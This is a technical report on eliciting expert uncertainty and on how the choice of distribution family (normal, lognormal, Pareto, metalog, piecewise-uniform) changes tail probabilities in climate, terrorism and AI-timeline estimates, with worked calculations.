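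*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) studied whether the number of steps used to elicit an interval affects overconfidence. In the three-step version, the analyst sets a confidence level and the expert gives an interval to match it. In the four-step version, the expert gives an interval first and then states how confident they are that it contains the true value. Asking for the two ends of the interval separately also seems to help. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite an experiment in which this slightly reduced overconfidence, perhaps because people search their knowledge twice and find more varied evidence.

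The drawback is that different experts end up with different confidence levels. One might be 60% sure of an interval and another 85% sure, and the analyst has to convert them to a common level before comparing or averaging them. A simple method is to stretch each side of the interval in proportion. If the best guess is $B$, the ends are $L$ and $U$, the stated confidence is $c$ and the target is $t$, the new ends are

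$$L'=B-\frac{t}{c}(B-L),\qquad U'=B+\frac{t}{c}(U-B).$$

Suppose an expert gives a range of 2 to 50 years, with a best guess of 10, and is 60% confident in that range. Stretching it to 90% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.5, which gives −2 to 70 years. This is exact only if the probability is spread evenly on each side of the best guess, out to the new ends and beyond. A normal curve with 20% of its probability below 2 years and 20% above 50 has a 90% interval of −21 to 73 years, while a lognormal curve that meets the same conditions has a 90% interval of 0.4 to 232 years (all calculated here).

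So the analyst has chosen a shape before fitting anything, and the choice moves the top of the interval from about 70 years to 232. An analyst can also easily mix incompatible shapes, for example by stretching the interval in proportion and then fitting a lognormal. In this example the lognormal can't be fitted at all, because the stretched interval has a 5th percentile of −2 and a lognormal allows only positive values.

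### Wrong confidence and wrong family

The same arithmetic shows how much overconfidence matters compared with the choice of family. Suppose an expert gives 2 to 50 years as a 90% interval, but the modeller has reason to think it should be treated as a 60% interval. The two ends then become the 20th and 80th percentiles. Replacing 1.645 with 0.842 in the formulas for $\sigma$ raises the normal's standard deviation from 14.6 to 28.5 years and the lognormal's $\sigma$ from 0.98 to 1.91. All figures in the table were calculated for this report.

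| Fit to 2–50 years | Median (years) | Within 5 years | Beyond 30 years | Beyond 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 90% confidence | 26 | 7.5% | 39% | 0.00002% |
| Normal, 60% confidence | 26 | 23% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Lognormal, 90% confidence | 10 | 24% | 13% | 0.9% |
| Lognormal, 60% confidence | 10 | 36% | 28% | 11% |

Neither overconfidence nor the choice of distribution family dominates the error in the estimated probability of a wait longer than a century. Starting from a normal distribution fitted to the interval at 90% confidence, correcting only the confidence gives a probability of 0.5%, and switching only to a lognormal gives 0.9%. Making both changes gives 11%, because a wider interval gives the lognormal a much longer upper tail. At a hit rate of 50%, which is typical of the experiments, the probability would be 1.9% with the normal and 17% with the lognormal (calculated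 here).

The median, by contrast, depends only on the family, because widening an interval around its centre doesn't move the centre. A modeller who only needs the median date can therefore largely ignore overconfidence, provided the expert's misses fall equally on both sides. Widening does change the mean, which for the lognormal rises from 16 years to 62, beyond the top of the expert's range. The normal fit becomes hard to defend because it puts 18% of its probability on negative waiting times (these figures were calculated for this report).

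Calibration research can't show which distribution family to use, though. A hit rate measures how often intervals contain the truth, but not how far outside the truth falls when they miss. To turn a 60% hit rate into the probability of a wait beyond 100 years, the modeller still has to assume a curve.

### The Sheffield method

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is meant to avoid the problem by using percentiles that people find easier to judge. O'Hagan, one of its developers, thinks it unwise to describe an expert's uncertainty with the 5th and 95th percentiles, given the evidence that people judge them badly.

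Before the experts meet, the facilitator collects the relevant evidence in a dossier, so that they don't rely on whatever comes to mind first. Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range. The facilitator asks them to imagine someone reporting that the true value lies just outside it. If they would believe the report, they should widen the range. The range is meant to make them think about extremes before they settle on a central value, and the software doesn't treat its ends as percentiles.

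Next, the expert gives a median and then the two quartiles. The expert supplies all these numbers because a number suggested by someone else can act as an anchor. O'Hagan tested this on two groups of about 90 people attending his courses. He asked both groups for the probability that England and Wales had more than 2 million Muslims and the probability that they had more than 8 million, but he varied the order of the questions. The group that saw the 8 million question first gave higher average probabilities to both.

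An alternative is to divide the range into bins and have the expert distribute counters among them. In a dissertation, Haran developed a related method that has people assign a probability to every interval across the whole range of possible values, and found that it reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. SHELF's guidance still recommends quartiles over bins. People tend to spread probability too evenly across whatever bins they see, so their answers depend on how the analyst drew the bins. This tendency would also widen people's intervals, so some of the improvement from bins might come from this bias offsetting overconfidence.

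The software then fits curves. Oakley (2024), in *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, documents the procedure. If the expert has put probability $p_i$ below the value $x_i$, and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of a candidate curve, meaning the probability it puts below each value, the software chooses the curve's parameters to minimise

$$\sum_i \left(F(x_i)-p_i\right)^2.$$

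It does this for the normal, Student t, skew-normal, gamma, lognormal, log-t and beta families, and for mirror images of some of them, which are used for quantities with a long lower tail. It leaves out any family that needs limits the expert hasn't given. It labels the family with the smallest sum as the best fit. Oakley warns that with only three judgements this will probably be the skew-normal, simply because it has three parameters to adjust.

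When there are several experts, they now see each other's answers, discuss the reasons for them, and agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. This is easier than agreeing on what they themselves believe, and O'Hagan says that no group of his has failed to do it. The facilitator usually asks for these final judgements in a different form, as probabilities of exceeding three chosen values, so that the experts don't simply negotiate a compromise median. The software fits curves again, and the facilitator reports features the experts never stated, such as the fitted 95th percentile. If these look wrong, the experts revise their judgements or choose another distribution family.

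That feedback is essential because curves that fit an expert's judgements equally well can have very different tails. Suppose an expert gives a median of 10 years and quartiles of 5.2 and 19.3. The lognormal fitted to 2 to 50 years has these quartiles, so it fits perfectly. A log-t curve with three degrees of freedom, the software's default, also fits perfectly, but its chance of a wait beyond 100 years is 3.8% rather than 0.9%, and its 95th percentile is 76 years rather than 50 (calculated here). The facilitator could ask which 95th percentile sounds right, but experts are worst at answering questions about the tails, and SHELF was designed to avoid them.

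### Cooke's piecewise-uniform construction

The Classical Model uses experts' 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles despite this problem, and deals with it by scoring the experts. An expert's weight is their accuracy on the calibration questions multiplied by a measure of how concentrated their distributions are. Accuracy varies much more than concentration, so an expert can't gain much by giving narrow intervals that miss the true values. In the 49 studies that Rongen and colleagues analysed, the weighted combination had an average accuracy score of 0.40, compared with 0.32 with equal weights, though they calculated both scores on the same questions that set the weights.

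The model also does not use a standard distribution family. It spreads probability evenly between each pair of neighbouring percentiles, so if an expert gives 2, 10 and 50 years, 45% is spread evenly between 2 and 10 and another 45% between 10 and 50. TU Delft calls this minimally informative because the expert gave no reason to favour any value within either range.

The expert hasn't said where the outer 5% on each side ends. The usual rule takes the range between the lowest and highest values given by any expert on the panel, including the true value if it is known, and extends it by 10% of its width at each end. For our expert alone, the 48-year range extends to −2.8 and 54.8, and the chance of a wait beyond 100 years is zero. If a colleague on the panel gives a 95th percentile of 200 years, the upper limit moves to 219.8. Our expert's top 5% then stretches from 50 to 219.8, and the chance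 of a wait beyond 100 years rises to 3.5% (all calculated here), even though our expert's answers haven't changed.

The meaning of "minimally" also depends on the scale, because an even spread over years isn't an even spread over their logarithms. With the same three percentiles, the chance of arrival within five years is 22% if the analyst spreads probability evenly over years and 31% if they do so over the logarithms of years (calculated here). The Classical Model lets the analyst choose this scale, called the background measure, and that choice has much the same effect as choosing a distribution family.

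### The metalog and its relatives

Analysts who want a smooth curve can use a quantile-parameterized distribution, one whose parameters are the expert's percentiles or are calculated directly from them. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) reviews the main types. These distributions can match three or more percentiles exactly, which two-parameter families generally can't.

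The best known is the metalog, which Keelin introduced in 2016. It starts from the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, and lets its centre and width change from one percentile to the next. Its formula gives the value $M(y)$ that has probability $y$ below it. With three terms it is

$$M_3(y)=a_1+a_2\ln\frac{y}{1-y}+a_3\,(y-0.5)\ln\frac{y}{1-y},$$

and the five-term version adds $a_4(y-0.5)+a_5(y-0.5)^2$. The first coefficient is the median, the second sets the width, and the third sets the skew.

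Fitting it requires only linear equations, one for each percentile. For 2, 10 and 50 years, $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.944$, so the equations are

$$a_1=10,\qquad 10+2.944a_2+1.325a_3=50,\qquad 10-2.944a_2+1.325a_3=2,$$

and the solution is $a_2=8.15$ and $a_3=12.08$ (calculated here). The curve passes exactly through all three points, without any searching for a best fit.

Some answers have no valid solution, because the curve contains negative probabilities unless $M(y)$ rises with $y$. If an expert's interval runs from 2 to 50 years, the three-term metalog is invalid when the median is below about 8 years (calculated here). Setting a lower or upper limit can fix this. Rongen and colleagues had to set limits for very skewed answers in the Delft data, and they could fit many of the five-percentile answers only by splitting the distribution at the median and fitting the halves separately.

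Matching more percentiles doesn't determine the tail either. The metalog above has a 0.17% chance of a wait beyond 100 years and a 1.2% chance of a negative wait. Fitting the metalog to the logarithms of the same three answers (2, 10 and 50 years) rules out negative waits and raises the chance of a wait beyond 100 years to 1.5%. The lognormal with the same three percentiles gives 0.9% (all calculated here). A modeller who picks the metalog for its flexibility must still decide whether to fit it to years or to their logarithms, and that choice changes the chance of a wait beyond 100 years by a factor of more than eight.

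To manage this, Perepolkin and colleagues arrange the available distributions roughly by tail weight and suggest asking the expert for one further percentile, outside the original three. If the answer lies further out than the fitted curve implies, the analyst moves to the next heavier-tailed distribution. This is easy with the Myerson distributions, one group they describe, because the analyst can replace the normal curve at the core of the formula with a heavier-tailed one and still match all three percentiles. In our example, the standard Myerson distribution is the lognormal, which gives a 0.9% chance of a wait beyond a century. We calculate that the two heavier-tailed versions they recommend raise this to 1.5% and 1.7%. They advise against using a Cauchy curve at the core because it produces an odd spike of probability near the lower limit.

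### Testing curves against what experts actually say

Researchers can partly test whether any of these curves resembles the expert's beliefs. In 17 of the Delft studies, the experts gave five percentiles. Rongen and colleagues deleted the 25th and 75th, fitted piecewise-uniform and metalog curves to the remaining three, and checked where the deleted values fell on each curve.

Neither the piecewise-uniform curve nor the metalog did well. The piecewise-uniform curve was somewhat better on average, even though the metalog's smooth bell shape looks more natural. The metalog put too much probability in the middle half of the distribution, where the experts' answers implied a flatter curve. Habit may explain part of this, since in about 20% of cases the expert had put the 25th percentile exactly halfway between the 5th and the 50th, which a piecewise-uniform curve almost reproduces by construction.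 Rongen and colleagues conclude that an analyst who wants to know the shape should ask for more percentiles. They recommend the piecewise-uniform curve as the default because it is simple and always works. Their test covers only the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so it can't show which curve is better outside that range.

Outside the experts' intervals, the choice of curve had a large effect on how good the experts looked. The chi-squared test uses only the stated percentiles, so 27% of the experts passed it regardless of which curve the researchers fitted. The Anderson–Darling test also takes account of how far into the tail each true value falls, so it needs a complete curve. With piecewise-uniform curves, 46% of the experts passed it, compared with only 17% with metalogs. The piecewise-uniform tails often stretch a long way because they extend to cover the whole panel's answers,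 so a true value outside an expert's interval looks only mildly surprising. The same value looks extreme under a metalog, whose tails follow from the expert's own answers.

How experts are asked can matter as well as which curve is fitted to their answers. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) tested two question formats on a model of the cost-effectiveness of a prostate cancer drug. The model required an estimate of the proportion of patients with a rare spinal complication who would become paraplegic. No data existed, so the model's builders had used a uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

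Grigore and colleagues invited 27 specialists, interviewed seven and asked each to answer in both formats, in random order. In the histogram format, specialists placed 20 crosses on a chart. In the hybrid format, they gave the lowest, highest and most likely values, and then probabilities for four intervals between them. The researchers fitted a beta distribution to every answer and showed it to the specialist, who could revise it. Six specialists gave complete answers. The seventh gave up on the histogram, complaining that 20 crosses weren't enough.

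When the specialists were weighted equally, the average proportion was 0.10 with histograms and 0.14 with the hybrid format. When they were weighted by their answers to a calibration question, the averages were 0.09 and 0.19. Across these four versions, the model's cost per year of healthy life gained was between £162,600 and £175,500, compared with about £134,400 under the original uniform distribution. Replacing the uniform distribution with any of the four raised the result by at least 21%, while the choice of format and weighting changed it by at most 8% (percentages calculated here). All of these estimates were far above the British health service's threshold of £20,000 to £30,000, so the decision was unaffected.

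The trial had too few experts (six) to rank the two formats, and it used beta distributions throughout, so it didn't test the choice of family. It does suggest that a placeholder distribution deserves more suspicion than the details of how an analyst questions the experts. It also shows that an estimate isn't necessarily robust just because the decision stays the same when the distribution changes. If the threshold had been £150,000, switching from the uniform distribution to the experts' answers would have reversed the decision.

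### When there are no data to correct the curve

Statisticians developed many of these methods for cases where the expert's distribution is a starting point that the analyst will update with measurements. Gosling suspects that the tails will often make little difference in such cases. But they can have serious consequences if there are no data, or if the data are far from what the expert expected.

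The standard normal curve and the Cauchy curve with the same quartiles illustrate the second case. Suppose a measurement with a standard error of 1 comes back as 10. An analyst who started with the normal curve will estimate 5, halfway between the curve's centre at 0 and the measurement. One who started with the Cauchy, which allows for large surprises, will largely abandon the expert's view and estimate about 9.8 (calculated here). In the first case, there is no data to correct the fitted tail, so it directly affects the answer. Most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are in this position.

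Gosling recommends checking how sensitive the results are to the tails and showing experts what the fitted curve implies. He also points to a nonparametric approach that Oakley and O'Hagan set out in the work where they criticised forcing experts' beliefs into a distribution family. They treat the expert's density curve as unknown and put a probability distribution over the possible curves. Before hearing any answers, the analyst assumes only that the curve is smooth and roughly resembles some standard shape. The analyst then keeps only the curves that agree with the expert's percentiles. Each probability calculated from these curves has a range, which reflects how little the expert specified.

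The range is narrow between closely spaced percentiles and wide where the expert gave no percentiles. Gosling, Oakley and O'Hagan later extended the method to experts whose beliefs have heavy tails. Gosling acknowledges that these models don't fully account for the imprecision of the percentiles. They also require the analyst to assume a starting shape, and the results still depend heavily on that shape far beyond the last percentile, where there are no answers to correct it.

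## What can justify one family over another?

An expert's percentiles don't determine the distribution family, so modellers often justify their choice by how the quantity arises. The textbook rules are that many small effects produce a normal distribution when they add up and a lognormal when they multiply, that a beta suits a quantity with hard limits, and that a gamma or similar distribution suits a waiting time. These rules work well for machine parts and gas fields, but AI quantities often don't meet their conditions.

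### Adding and multiplying

The case for a normal distribution rests on the central limit theorem, which requires a sum of many independent effects with none dominant. The time until advanced AI could be seen as the sum of the times taken by many research steps, but those steps share the same computing budgets and researchers. If they all speed up or slow down together, the distribution of the total time takes its shape from whatever drives their common pace. One unexpectedly hard step could also take longer than all the others combined.

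The same theorem, applied to logarithms, gives a lognormal for a product of many independent positive factors. EpiX Analytics, a risk consultancy, gives the example of the volume of gas in a reserve, which is the product of the formation's area, thickness, pressure, porosity and gas-to-liquid ratio. It also suggests the lognormal for quantities that people can estimate to within a factor of two or ten. Many AI inputs fit that description, and some timeline models use lognormals for the time AI's abilities take to double.

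When an estimate multiplies only three or four factors, the factor with the widest distribution will largely determine the shape of the product's distribution. If any factor might be zero, such as the number of attacks that succeed, the product can't be lognormal, because a lognormal variable is always positive.

A small change to the multiplicative story can also change the family. Suppose a malicious program starts with one unit of damage and doubles it every day, and defenders have an even chance each day of stopping it. Each extra day doubles the damage and halves the probability of getting that far, so the chance of exceeding $x$ is roughly proportional to $1/x$. More generally, if damage grows continuously at rate $g$ and defenders stop it at a constant rate $\lambda$, then

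$$P(X>x)=x^{-\lambda/g}.$$

This is a power law, or Pareto distribution, and its exponent $\lambda/g$ is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail, and at 1 or below the average is infinite. If the program instead ran for a fixed number of days with random daily growth, the damage would be approximately lognormal. Data may not be enough to tell which process produced the damage. The University of Vermont lecture slides *Lognormals and friends* (2020) show a very wide lognormal and a power law nearly agreeing over four orders of magnitude.

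A more basic problem with arguing from mechanism is that a mechanism describes variation between cases, while an expert's distribution describes uncertainty about a single number. Gas fields may vary lognormally in volume, but a geologist who has surveyed one field thoroughly could still have bell-shaped uncertainty about its volume. Advanced AI will have one arrival date, so there is no population of dates for a mechanism to describe. The product argument still applies if the expert reached the answer by multiplying several uncertain numbers with independent errors, and a modeller can ask whether the expert did so.

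### Limits and waiting times

A hard limit is a good reason to choose a family that stays within it, but several families do. Suppose an expert gives a 90% interval of 0.1% to 10% for the probability that some attack succeeds. A beta distribution fitted to that interval has a median of about 2%. A logit-normal distribution (a normal curve on the logarithm of the odds) also stays between 0 and 1, but its median is about 1% (both medians calculated here). For many AI quantities, the limit is unclear. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, but nobody knows the most an AI-enabled attack could cost.

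The hazard rate, the rate at which an event occurs among cases where it hasn't happened yet, can justify a choice of family for waiting times. A constant hazard rate gives an exponential distribution. If a milestone requires several stages in sequence, each with the same constant hazard rate, the total wait follows a gamma distribution. Engineers also use the lognormal for waiting times. PTC's *Lognormal Distribution*, a help page for engineering software, calls it probably the main alternative to the Weibull distribution. The page recommends the lognormal when failure results from effects that multiply, as when stress widens a crack and the wider crack increases the stress.

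The modeller can use the hazard rate to question the expert. According to University at Buffalo teaching material, a normal distribution's hazard rate rises steadily, while a lognormal's rises and then falls. For the interval of 2 to 50 years, the normal fit has a hazard rate of about 2% a year after 10 years, 7% after 30 and 14% after 50, while the lognormal fit has rates of about 8%, 6% and 4% (calculated here). The modeller could therefore ask, "If the milestone still hasn't arrived after 30 years, would you expect the remaining wait to be shorter or longer than you would have expected after 10?"

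An expert who thinks a long delay would reveal some unforeseen obstacle has a reason to prefer the lognormal, while one who thinks progress accumulates whether or not anyone can see it has a reason to prefer a family with a rising hazard rate. Both views are reasonable for AI, but experts can at least choose between them based on what they believe about the world, without having to estimate a 99th percentile.

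### One climate range, several tails

Climate economists have debated tails more thoroughly than almost anyone else. Much of the debate concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a "likely" range of 2 to 4.5 °C.

*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) fits a normal and a Pareto to the upper half of this distribution. Under both, there is a 50% chance of exceeding 3 °C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The table adds a lognormal, calculated for this report, with the same two probabilities.

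| Family | Above 6 °C | Above 8 °C | Above 10 °C | Above 12 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% | 0.03% | 0.00007% | 0.00000003% |
| Lognormal | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Pareto | 6% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Weitzman prints 0.3% for the normal at 8 °C, but his stated parameters give 0.03%. At 10 °C the Pareto probability is about 21,000 times the normal probability. The lognormal also counts as heavy-tailed, but its probability at 10 °C is only about a thirteenth of the Pareto's, so knowing that a distribution is heavy-tailed only loosely constrains its tail probabilities.

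Nearer the centre of the distribution, the normal can give a higher probability than the Pareto. Weitzman also calculates the eventual warming if greenhouse gases stabilise at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The chance of at least 5 °C is 29% with the normal and 25% with the Pareto, while the chance of at least 10 °C is 0.1% with the normal and 3.2% with the Pareto.

The IPCC's wording also allows other choices. It defined "likely" as a probability between 66% and 90%, which leaves between 5% and 17% above 4.5 °C if the remaining probability is split evenly between the two tails. Putting 5% above 4.5 °C instead of 15% lowers the Pareto's probability of exceeding 10 °C from 1.4% to 0.05% (calculated here).

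### Uncertainty about the spread

Weitzman also had a theoretical reason for expecting heavy tails, first published in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Suppose a quantity is normal with a known centre, but the modeller has to estimate its standard deviation from data. The prediction is then an average of the normal curves for each possible standard deviation, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data. Almost all of the probability far from the centre comes from the wide curves, so the average has a heavier tail than the single curve with the best estimate of the standard deviation.

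Under the usual assumptions about the unknown spread, averaging normal distributions over it gives a Student t distribution, whose tail is a power law. Suppose ten observations have a root-mean-square distance of 1 from the centre, and the spread has a standard vague prior. The chance that the next value exceeds the centre by more than 1 is then 17.0%, compared with 15.9% under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of exactly 1. The chance that it exceeds the centre by more than 5 is 0.027%, over 900 times the normal distribution's 0.00003% (calculated here). More data would shrink the difference, but records of ordinary events contain little information about extreme ones.

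An expert's interval has the same problem, because the modeller doesn't know how overconfident the expert is. If 2 to 50 years is a true 90% interval, the chance of a wait beyond 100 years is 0.00002% under a normal distribution and 0.9% under a lognormal. If it is equally likely to be a true 90% interval or a true 60% interval, those chances rise to 0.24% and 6% (calculated here).

This doesn't quite prove that tails should be heavy. An average of two normal curves, or of any number whose spreads stay below some maximum, still has a thin tail far enough out. To get a power law, the modeller must allow arbitrarily large spreads and let their probability shrink slowly enough. So the modeller still has to choose a distribution, this time for the spread, with hardly any data to guide the choice. Even so, I think a very small tail probability that relies on one guessed standard deviation is almost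 certainly too small.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reach a similar conclusion by a simpler route. If $X$ is a catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(X|A)P(A)+P(X|\text{not }A)P(\text{not }A).$$

When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only $P(X|A)$, the probability if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million. The same calculation applies to distribution families. A modeller who gives 95% credence to the normal fit to 2 to 50 years, and the other 5% to the lognormal, should put the chance of a wait beyond a century at about 0.05%, more than 2,000 times what the normal alone gives (calculated here). For moderate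 probabilities the correction hardly matters, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge.

### Infinite expected benefits

Heavy tails matter more when harm grows quickly with the size of the event. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which combines a heavy tail with fast-growing harm, the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe can be infinite.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, sets out a simplified version. Warming of $T$ degrees reduces consumption to $1/(1+T)$ of its normal level. The value of one more unit of consumption, which economists call marginal utility, is then $(1+T)^\eta$, where $\eta$ measures how much more people value extra consumption when they have little. The expected benefit of reducing warming depends on the average of this quantity over all possible temperatures. If warming follows a Pareto distribution with tail index $\alpha$, starting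 from zero, that average is

$$\int_0^\infty (1+T)^\eta\,\alpha(1+T)^{-\alpha-1}\,dT.$$

Pindyck compares a Pareto distribution with $\alpha=4/3$ to an exponential distribution. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 °C of warming, but the chance of at least 10 °C is 4.1% under the Pareto and 0.67% under the exponential. With $\eta=2$, the average is infinite under the Pareto and 13 under the exponential. Taken literally, the infinite average means society should give up nearly all its income for even a slight reduction in warming.

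Few economists take Weitzman's theorem literally, and both Pindyck and William Nordhaus replied to him in a journal symposium in 2011. Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In Pindyck's formula, for example, the integral is infinite only when $\eta$ is at least as large as $\alpha$, so with the same Pareto tail and $\eta=1$ the average is just 4. A lognormal tail is also heavy, but it gives a finite average for any $\eta$ (both results calculated here).

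Pindyck himself objects that marginal utility can't be infinite. Near-zero consumption would mean death, and people put a very large but finite value on avoiding death. Once marginal utility has a ceiling, the expected benefit is finite under any distribution, and the thinner tail can justify more spending than the fatter one. If marginal utility stops rising at 5 °C, its average is 10.4 under the exponential and 7.9 under the Pareto. If it stops rising at 15 °C, the averages are 13.0 and 17.0 (calculated here from Pindyck's formulas). The exponential gives the higher average under the low ceiling because it makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36% chance of at least 2 °C compared with the Pareto's 23%, and a low ceiling gives moderate warming more influence on the result.

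That removes the infinity, but Weitzman can fairly reply that the result now depends on where the modeller puts the ceiling, which can't be determined from past data. Pindyck's figures tend to support this, since moving the ceiling reverses which distribution justifies more spending. Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put heavy-tailed inputs into a full model of the climate and economy and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, although the weight given to future generations could still matter. Weitzman (2013), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, later proposed that a decision maker who is unsure how quickly the tail declines should assume a fatter tail when considering worse damage.

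The number of people now alive who could die in an AI catastrophe also has a maximum, so the expected number of these deaths is finite under every family. The modeller still has to choose how close to that maximum the distribution can reach.

### What 13,274 attacks leave open

With enough data, it might be possible to estimate the tail directly from the record. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) used records of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. It estimated the probability that at least one attack in that period would kill at least as many people as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which the database put at 2,749 deaths.

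They removed that attack from the data, leaving a largest event of about 500 deaths. They then fitted three families to the attacks that killed at least ten people: a power law, a lognormal, and a stretched exponential (a Weibull with a heavy tail). To account for sampling error, they refitted each family to 10,000 random resamples of the data. They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021, assuming 400, 2,000 or 10,000 deadly attacks a year.

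| Tail family | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The power-law estimate for 1968–2007 has a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 41%, while the lognormal's runs from 6% to 17%, so sampling error doesn't explain the whole gap. Also estimating where the power-law tail begins raises that estimate to 35% and widens its interval to 18–67%. Likelihood tests couldn't distinguish the power law from either alternative. Only about 8% of the attacks killed ten or more people, so the tail contains far fewer observations than the full dataset, and none of the remaining attacks came close to the size in question.

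Still, the families differ by a factor of about three here, compared with 21,000 in the climate example. Clauset and Woodard fitted three heavy-tailed families to the same large attacks, so the fits are necessarily similar over much of the range. They then had to extrapolate only to an event five or six times larger than the biggest one left in the data. An AI risk modeller with one expert's interval has neither a set of observed events to fit nor such a short extrapolation.

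In the forecasts, the assumed number of attacks matters more than the choice of family. Under the power law, going from 400 to 2,000 attacks a year raises the probability from 12% to 46%. All these figures assume that future attacks come from the same distribution as past ones, and a new technology could easily break that assumption.

### Taleb and Tetlock on probability forecasts

The terrorism estimates give the probability of crossing a threshold, which says little by itself about how bad things will be beyond it. Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former derivatives trader, has used this point against the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments reward people for accurate probabilities. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write $P_K$ for the probability that a loss exceeds $K$ and $G_K$ for the contribution of those losses to the expected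 loss. The two are related by

$$G_K=K P_K+\int_K^\infty P_x\,dx.$$

The first term counts every loss above $K$ as if it were exactly $K$. The integral adds the excess, and with a heavy tail it can be much larger than the first term.

If the true chance that damage exceeds $1 billion is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% is equally accurate whatever the shape of the tail above that threshold, but the expected loss depends on that shape. If the tail is a power law with index 3, damage above the threshold averages $1.5 billion and adds $15 million to the expected loss. With an index of 1.1, it averages $11 billion and adds $110 million, and with an index of 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite (calculated here).

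Taleb and colleagues add that small errors in a probability can become very large errors in the corresponding loss. On a power law with index $\alpha$, halving the probability multiplies the loss by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is a factor of 1.26 when $\alpha$ is 3 and a factor of 4 when it is 0.5 (calculated here). They put the index for pandemics and wars below 1. They recommend studying the whole distribution, particularly with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events. Some researchers also propose using this theory for AI losses.

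Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had argued in *False dichotomy alert* (2022) that Taleb's distinction was too sharp. According to Taleb and colleagues, they held that forecasters' probabilities can help flag tail risks and that the two approaches complement each other. Taleb and colleagues deny that the approaches are complementary, and ask what decision would change if forecasters refined their estimate of the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

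The formula partly supports Tetlock's side. $G_K$ consists entirely of exceedance probabilities, so a forecaster who could give accurate probabilities for every threshold would have described the whole tail. In the example, the chance of more than $10 billion in damage is one in 100,000 with an index of 3 and about one in 1,260 with an index of 1.1 (calculated here). Telling those apart would settle the question, but no tournament could score enough forecasts of such rare events to show who can do it. Taleb is right that skill at 1% or 15% doesn't establish skill at probabilities this small. The ordinary probabilities are still useful, because any estimate of expected loss needs $P_K$, and a decision about precautions usually needs at least a rough idea of it.

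### Choice by default

Many published estimates involve none of this reasoning, because the modeller types a range and the software supplies the family. In the Squiggle language, "5 to 50" means a lognormal, according to the current reference page, *Dist*. An older version of the documentation justified this shorthand by saying that lognormals are commonly used in practice.

Guesstimate's input guide doesn't specify a default among the normal, lognormal and uniform distributions, so a reader who sees "5 to 50" in a model has to check which one the modeller selected.

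As with the three factors of 1 to 100, lognormals give a lower expected value than normals. Multiplying three independent inputs of 5 to 50 gives about 8,200 on average with lognormals and 20,800 with normals (calculated here). Squiggle uses lognormals by default for these ranges, so a user who doesn't choose a family gets the lower figure.

Squiggle's "to" also rejects zero and negative numbers. This is a useful safeguard, but a modeller who thinks the damage might be zero may enter a tiny number instead. "1 to 50" has a median of 7.1, and "0.01 to 50" has a median of 0.71 (calculated here), so a lower end that the modeller may have seen as a formality changes the median by a factor of ten. A better model would give zero its own probability and use a lognormal only for nonzero damage, which Squiggle allows through its mixture function.

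Guesstimate can also miss rare outcomes. It draws 5,000 samples from a distribution with fixed parameters, according to Guesstimate's *Distributions*. In the earlier example with three lognormal factors, about 70% of simulations of this size would contain no product above ten million (calculated here). A modeller could switch from a normal to a lognormal, see no extreme results either time, and wrongly conclude that the family made no difference to the tail.

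## Do survey forecasts of AI dates depend on the fitted curve?

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI researchers collectively gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is the best-known result of the survey, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts calculated the year by fitting a gamma curve to each of 1,714 people's answers and averaging the curves. Other distribution families give almost the same aggregate forecast, but changing the wording of the question or the method of averaging can move it by decades.

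### From three answers to one curve

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities version of the timing questions). The other half estimated how likely the milestone was within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years version). Either way, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

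Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, choosing the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities. They then averaged the curves vertically. If $F_j(t)$ is the probability that person $j$'s curve gives to arrival by year $t$, the aggregate over $n$ people is

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}F_j(t),$$

and the headline date is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 50%.

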